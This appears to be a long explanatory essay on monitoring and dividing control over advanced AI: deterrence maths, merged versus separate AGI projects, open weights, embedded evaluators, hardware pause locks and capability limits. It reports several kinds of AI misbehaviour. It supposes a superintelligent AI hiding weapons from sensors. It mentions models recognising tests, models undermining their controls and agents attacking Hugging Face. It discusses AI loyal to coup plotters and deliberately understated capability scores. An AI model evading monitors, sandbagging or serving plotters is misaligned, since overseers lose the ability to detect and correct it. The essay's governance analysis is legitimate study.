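ThinThread was a weak test of shared monitoring because the NSA owned all of it and could remove the safeguards it had to obey. Requiring a judge's approval might not have been much of a check either, since the secret court that reviewed the NSA's requests approved almost all of them. Encryption would be harder to abandon if other institutions held parts of the key and the system stopped working without those parts.

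### When the risk of getting caught is enough

A monitoring system doesn't have to catch every attacker if most of them are afraid of getting caught. Let d be the probability of detection, G the attacker's gain from success, and L the loss from punishment. An attack doesn't pay when

(1 − d)G < dL

This is equivalent to d > G/(G + L). If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 40, any detection probability above 20 per cent is enough to deter the attacker. Deterrence depends on the probability the attacker expects, so uncertainty about which suppliers screen can deter people even where screening is patchy.

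An attack with many stages gives defenders many chances to detect it. If it takes ten steps, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Large attacks also need more people, any of whom might talk. Some computer-security specialists call this the attacker's dilemma. People who work in security often take the opposite view, that the attacker has the advantage, as the IRA did when it told the British government "we have only to be lucky once" after bombing the hotel where Margaret Thatcher was staying in 1984.

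The condition fails when the attacker doesn't care about punishment. If L is zero, an attack is worthwhile to the attacker at any detection probability below 100 per cent. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual consists of people like this, so the system has to stop their attacks rather than deter them. Suppose eight such people have the necessary skill, as in the earlier example, and each tries once. If the system stops 95 per cent of attempts, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Stopping 99 per cent would reduce this chance to about 8 per cent.

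The condition is also hard to satisfy if an attacker could win outright. If taking over the world is worth 1,000 to someone and the penalty for failure is still 40, the probability of detection has to exceed 96 per cent. Discovering the attack afterwards would be useless, because nobody would still have the power to punish the attacker.

A superintelligent AI could undermine this reasoning more thoroughly. It might build weapons underground or in space, where the sensors couldn't detect them, and the weapons might be of a kind nobody had thought to include among the triggers. It would also need no human accomplices who could give it away. Deterrence is therefore most useful against companies, governments and moderately capable AI systems that have a lot to lose. It might hold long enough for them to agree not to build anything stronger, but that agreement would need monitoring too.

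### Sensors that lie and leaks that nobody sees

Even perfect software can't help if its sensors supply false data. People who work on blockchains call this the oracle problem. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a program correctly checked the sample it received, but not that the sample came from the right freezer. Using several sensors with different owners makes the data harder to fake, provided one person can't fool them all in the same way.

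DNA screening partly avoids this problem because the supplier makes the molecule from the sequence it has just checked, so customers can't lie about what they are ordering, though they can still lie about why they want it. Checking at the point of manufacture therefore works much better than putting a camera in the laboratory. Few other dangerous activities pass through a point where they are so easy to check.

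Secret leaks may be harder to deal with than misuse of force. The members of an active shield can see when one of them uses force improperly and respond, but they see nothing when a member quietly copies private data and sells it. Foresight Institute points out that a system designed to hide what it observes makes it difficult to prove that nobody is looking.

Dividing the key among five institutions, so that any three can decrypt a record together, stops one dishonest institution from doing it alone. But three could still do it secretly, and the other two might never find out. The three-of-five rule worked well for launching a weapon partly because everyone would notice a launch. Requiring all five to decrypt a record would protect privacy better, but then any one of them could block a genuine investigation by refusing or by losing its part of the key.

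### Whoever switches it on first

A country able to install a restrained monitoring system everywhere could install an unrestrained one just as easily. Its rivals would have to trust it or act before it finished, which brings back the danger of a first strike. Foresight Institute wants all the powers to deploy the active shield at the same time, but the authors write, "We have no simple answer to this problem." They also admit they greatly fear that an active shield would be a permanent military takeover.

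They hope that defence pacts, trade and contacts between scientists will make the world more balanced beforehand. British merchants who were losing business, for example, were among the strongest supporters of peace with the American colonies. The Pugwash conferences kept American and Soviet scientists talking through the Cuban missile crisis and the Vietnam War, and did background work for arms treaties. But no leading power has ever agreed to put its forces under a system that could overpower them, and the shield would require at least the United States and China to do so.

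### Decentralised, or a world government in parts

DNA screening is mostly decentralised, since many companies do it and several governments make the rules. This also leaves many gaps. The most centralised part may be the list of dangerous sequences, since an omission would affect every supplier that used the same list. A second, independently compiled list would catch many of the omissions but cause more false alarms.

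A complete active shield would be much closer to a world government. It would enforce one set of rules everywhere and be able to defeat any member that resisted. Dividing it among many owners would make it harder for one of them to abuse, but people who disliked the rules would still have nowhere else to go.

If the triggers covered only a few weapons, states would keep control of taxes, borders and most other things, and the shield would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. But new weapons will appear, so somebody must be able to add triggers, and they could also add one for tax evasion or for criticising the government. How many parties must agree to a new trigger, and whether triggers expire unless those parties renew them, may therefore matter more than how many parties own the sensors.

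## Dividing control over advanced AI

Control over advanced AI consists of at least four powers: building models, running them, inspecting them and stopping them. A country can divide each one separately. For example, it could let five companies build models and still give a single agency the power to stop all five. Dividing power among many holders makes some of these powers safer and others more dangerous.

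### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if Western countries merged their competing AGI projects into one. A merger could reduce racing, since competition gives a company a reason to release a model before it has finished testing it. But teams inside one project can race too, and regulation could slow down separate companies. Competition also gives companies a reason to publish safety research and look for faults in one another's systems.

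The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. A merged project could pool its members' chips and get further ahead, which would leave more time to pause before building superintelligence. If the lead grew from six months to ten, the project could stop for nine months and still be first. However, China might merge its own projects in response, and a large official project might be slow. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

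Merging AI projects might make theft of model weights, the trained numbers that make a model work, less likely. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 5 per cent chance a year of having its best model's weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. A merger would increase the risk only if the merged project were nearly three times as likely to suffer a theft as a single company. That could happen, because the merged project would be a more valuable target and might attract earlier and more determined attacks. Forethought also thinks the American government could provide or require strong security at several companies.

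Forethought tentatively opposes a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power. The merged project would have no competitors with the expertise to expose wrongdoing and less reason to sell its best models widely, and it would probably work very closely with the government. Its founders could build in checks and balances, but a later government could remove these more easily than it could get rid of competitors.

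The paper calls this a best guess and says that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. It also puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who put it at 50 per cent could accept most of the paper's reasoning and still prefer one project, if that project would be more careful.

### Coups

Part of the worry about power is that AI could make coups easier. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) identify three ways this could happen. Leaders could use an AI workforce loyal only to them in place of soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people rely on. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. Forethought's summary of the report, *AI-enabled coups*, describes heads of state, military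 officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters, even in established democracies.

Having several AI projects helps most by reducing exclusive access to advanced AI, but it also means more leaders who might attempt a coup. Suppose each project's leaders have a 3 per cent chance of attempting one, and an attempt would succeed half the time if there were only one project. The risk of a successful coup with one project is then 1.5 per cent. With three projects, the country is safer only if competition reduces an attempt's chance of success to below about 17 per cent. That might well happen if the rivals have similar AI, but is less likely if they are a year behind.

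Davidson and colleagues treat concentration of control within a project as a separate problem from concentration between projects. A chief executive who can secretly retrain a company's models is dangerous even if the company has four competitors, particularly if the army buys from it. The remedy is to divide authority inside the company and let outsiders examine the models.

Some designs combine features of a single project and multiple projects. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, while private companies adapted and sold the models. Alternatively, companies could build models separately but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable one. A third idea is to require the leading project to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. This would limit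 its lead but also give more organisations access to powerful models.

Governments could also build AGI together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of unfinished papers, explores this option. The governments would have to agree on who controlled the AGI, and a dispute over terms could stop the project, as one stopped the Baruch Plan.

### Models that anyone can run

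When a company runs a model on its own computers, customers can use the model only if the company agrees. This is a weak form of joint control, like buying DNA from a supplier that screens orders. The company can refuse a request, close an account, or fix a fault for all users at once. An open-weight model allows independent possession, because anyone with the hardware can run it and remove its safeguards.

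Independent possession of AI models has advantages. A hospital can use an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, and a small country can keep using one after a foreign supplier cuts it off. Researchers can study the weights directly. Independent possession also makes it harder for one company or government to decide what everyone else's AI will do. OpenAI argues that the future is safer if power is broadly distributed, although it has a commercial interest in not having to merge with its competitors.

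The main disadvantage of publishing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them. If 10,000 people download a model and 99.9 per cent of them delete it on request, ten copies remain, and anyone who has one can publish it again. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release can warn people but can't withdraw the model. It therefore makes sense to require much stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before offering the same model as a service.

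The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading ones, and those that run on a home computer are up to about a year behind. OpenAI expects open models to approach today's frontier and become broadly available, and its president, Greg Brockman, describes a limited "defenders window" before that happens. If the lag is eight months, defenders have that long to find and repair flaws with a leading model before attackers can run a similar one without supervision. That may be enough time to fix a web browser, but it is probably too short for the software in a power station.

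Two disputes in 2026 show how hard it is to lengthen the lag. One is about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September, The Next Web reported that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. A developer can keep its weights secret and still give away some of its model's abilities, because the answers it sells to customers are the ones a competitor needs. It could check customers' identities and block suspicious patterns of questions, but it would then have to watch honest customers more closely too. According to Reuters, one American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

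The other dispute is about chips, which are easier to restrict because factories have to make them and data centres have to house them. Chinese developers had got around earlier limits by renting chips in other countries. On 19 November the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to those chips completely. This is only a forecast, but it suggests that chip controls can slow a developer down. The controls don't affect models that people have already downloaded.

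### Inspectors inside the companies

Outside inspectors used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses a lot. A model can do harm while its developer is still using it internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during development, long before a final test would have taken place. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

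In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes.

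Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the aim was to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers when they depended on redacted evidence, but readers can't check most of its reasons.

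METR does seem willing to contradict its host. In May, METR (2026) wrote that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

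OpenAI's arrangements look weaker. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with a defined task. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not keep Altman's promise. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports that many safety researchers said much the same.

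Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work. By 4 December it had done so, saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo could not reach a definite answer, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

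These inspectors reach their conclusions fairly independently, but they depend much more on the companies for what they can see. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free computing from them. The companies choose their inspectors and decide how much access to give them, so a company could decline to invite back an inspector whose report it disliked. METR is also working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect the assessment of both. None of these inspectors can stop a company from going ahead; they can only publish a warning and rely on others to act on it.

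The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading companies signed in September, includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors will start before the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

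Letting companies choose and pay their auditors has failed elsewhere. Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, in 2013. Auditors hired by the factories routinely reported illegal pollution as legal. Auditors whom the researchers assigned at random and paid from a central fund reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The researchers also rechecked some of the readings, which may explain part of the improvement. A similar fund for AI would remove one reason for auditors to please the company, although there may be too few qualified auditors to assign at random.

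### A weekly signature

The hardware pause Buterin proposes in *d/acc* would let outsiders stop AI as well as inspect it. A lock built into industrial AI hardware would shut the hardware down unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. The lock would not apply to consumer computers, and Buterin wants at least one of the bodies to have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not approve one company's computers and switch off another's. Ordinary rules might exempt armed forces, but this design would make that hard.

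The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical time. The effect of such a cut would not last much longer. If programs kept becoming three times more efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, they would make up for a 90 per cent cut in about two years and a 99 per cent cut in about four. Research would probably slow during the pause, so making up for the cut might take longer.

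All three bodies must agree to continue, so any one of them can halt everything. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing in a given week, the chance of a false halt that week is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. False halts would then occur in seven or eight weeks a year, and no hospital or bank could rely on computers that stopped that often. To keep the yearly chance of a false halt to 10 per cent, each body could wrongly refuse only about once in 28 years.

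Requiring fewer signatures reduces false halts but makes it easier to miss a real danger. The table assumes that each body has a 20 per cent chance of signing when it should refuse:

| Signatures needed to keep running | False halt in an ordinary week | Failure to halt in a dangerous week |
|---|---|---|
| All 3 | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.01% | 48.8% |

Buterin's rule is reasonable if a missed danger could end civilisation and a false halt wastes a few days' work. But a signatory could also withhold its signature on purpose, and a government that controlled one could threaten to shut down the world's data centres until it got what it wanted. A halt would also switch off the AI systems that defenders use to find and repair software flaws. A grace period after a missed signature would help with honest mistakes, but it would delay a real emergency stop by the same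 amount.

The scheme also can't affect chips that people already own. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing grows 3.75-fold a year, which is roughly what Genewein and colleagues' figures for spending and hardware imply, and every new chip has the lock. Unlocked chips would then fall below 10 per cent of the total after about 21 months and below 1 per cent after three and a half years. Until then, a pause could not reach Buterin's target. A state could also secretly make chips without the lock, so the scheme needs inspectors with access to factories and data centres.

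Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes that the United States race to a decisive advantage and then in effect force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks this plan could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control, and would rather limit everyone equally.

### Stopping a rival by force

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one country came close to building an AI that could dominate the rest, its rivals could already stop it by sabotaging the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it could deter anyone from trying. They also argue against an American "Manhattan Project" for AI because it would be an obvious target for such attacks.

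Under deterrence, each state can stop a rival's project on its own, without a treaty. But the same false alarms that would cause a few days' delay under Buterin's scheme could start a war under this one. Deterrence also works only if rivals can tell how advanced a project is, which is difficult when progress comes from better software rather than larger data centres. States may act this way if they have no agreement, which would be a good reason to make one.

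### Agreed limits and how to measure them

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They say in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, so they want to limit several developers rather than merge them. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that cheated.

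OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely pieces of text. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the "loss". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss on OpenAI's own private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. These losses are equivalent to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. Because this small change corresponds to a huge difference in ability, even a slight error in setting or measuring the limit could matter a great deal.

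Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the company's own loss figures and several criticisms. Loss does not measure abilities that models gain from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Developers who limited only loss would probably do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

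A developer could also make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, considers this the most worrying objection, because the measure works only if developers respect the spirit of the rules. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so the numbers are not comparable. An outside body could make them comparable by testing every model on the same secret text, but this would not stop a developer from deliberately holding back its score.

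Kaplan still considers loss a far better measure of ability than total computing, and the criticisms are mostly reasons to use several measures together. The lack of enforcement is harder to fix. Agreed limits allow finer control than a hardware lock, which can only stop everything or let everything run, but a company can exceed them. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A law could bind every developer in one country, though not those abroad.

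Governments can already intervene in some cases. In the summer of 2026, the US government restricted or delayed access to leading models twice within about five weeks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

### Competition and the pace of development

People inside AI companies say competition makes it hard to slow down. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Their statement says that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as Axios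 reports in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, "at a real competitive cost". This is evidence that a company can stop alone, though the complaint about competition suggests it won't want to do so often.

But competition can't explain all of the speed. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A single project would have the same help. The original Manhattan Project also continued after Germany had clearly failed to build a bomb. Joseph Rotblat left for that reason, but nearly all the other scientists stayed.

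Competition has also produced some safety measures. Altman promised evaluators access after Anthropic did, and Anthropic published its loss figures after OpenAI published its own. These measures are useful, but they require a much smaller sacrifice than a long pause would, and OpenAI's evaluators have so far received less access than Altman promised.

Dividing the power to build advanced AI probably speeds up development, and it makes a voluntary halt much harder because every developer has to take part. If five developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing to a necessary pause, the chance that all five agree is 33 per cent. Dividing the power to stop development can have the opposite effect. If hardware needs signatures from all of three bodies to run, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing when it should, the chance of a pause is more than 99 per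 cent. Several companies could therefore keep building models without making a pause impossible, provided that none could run its hardware without the signatures, but no country has yet agreed to put such a lock on its chips.
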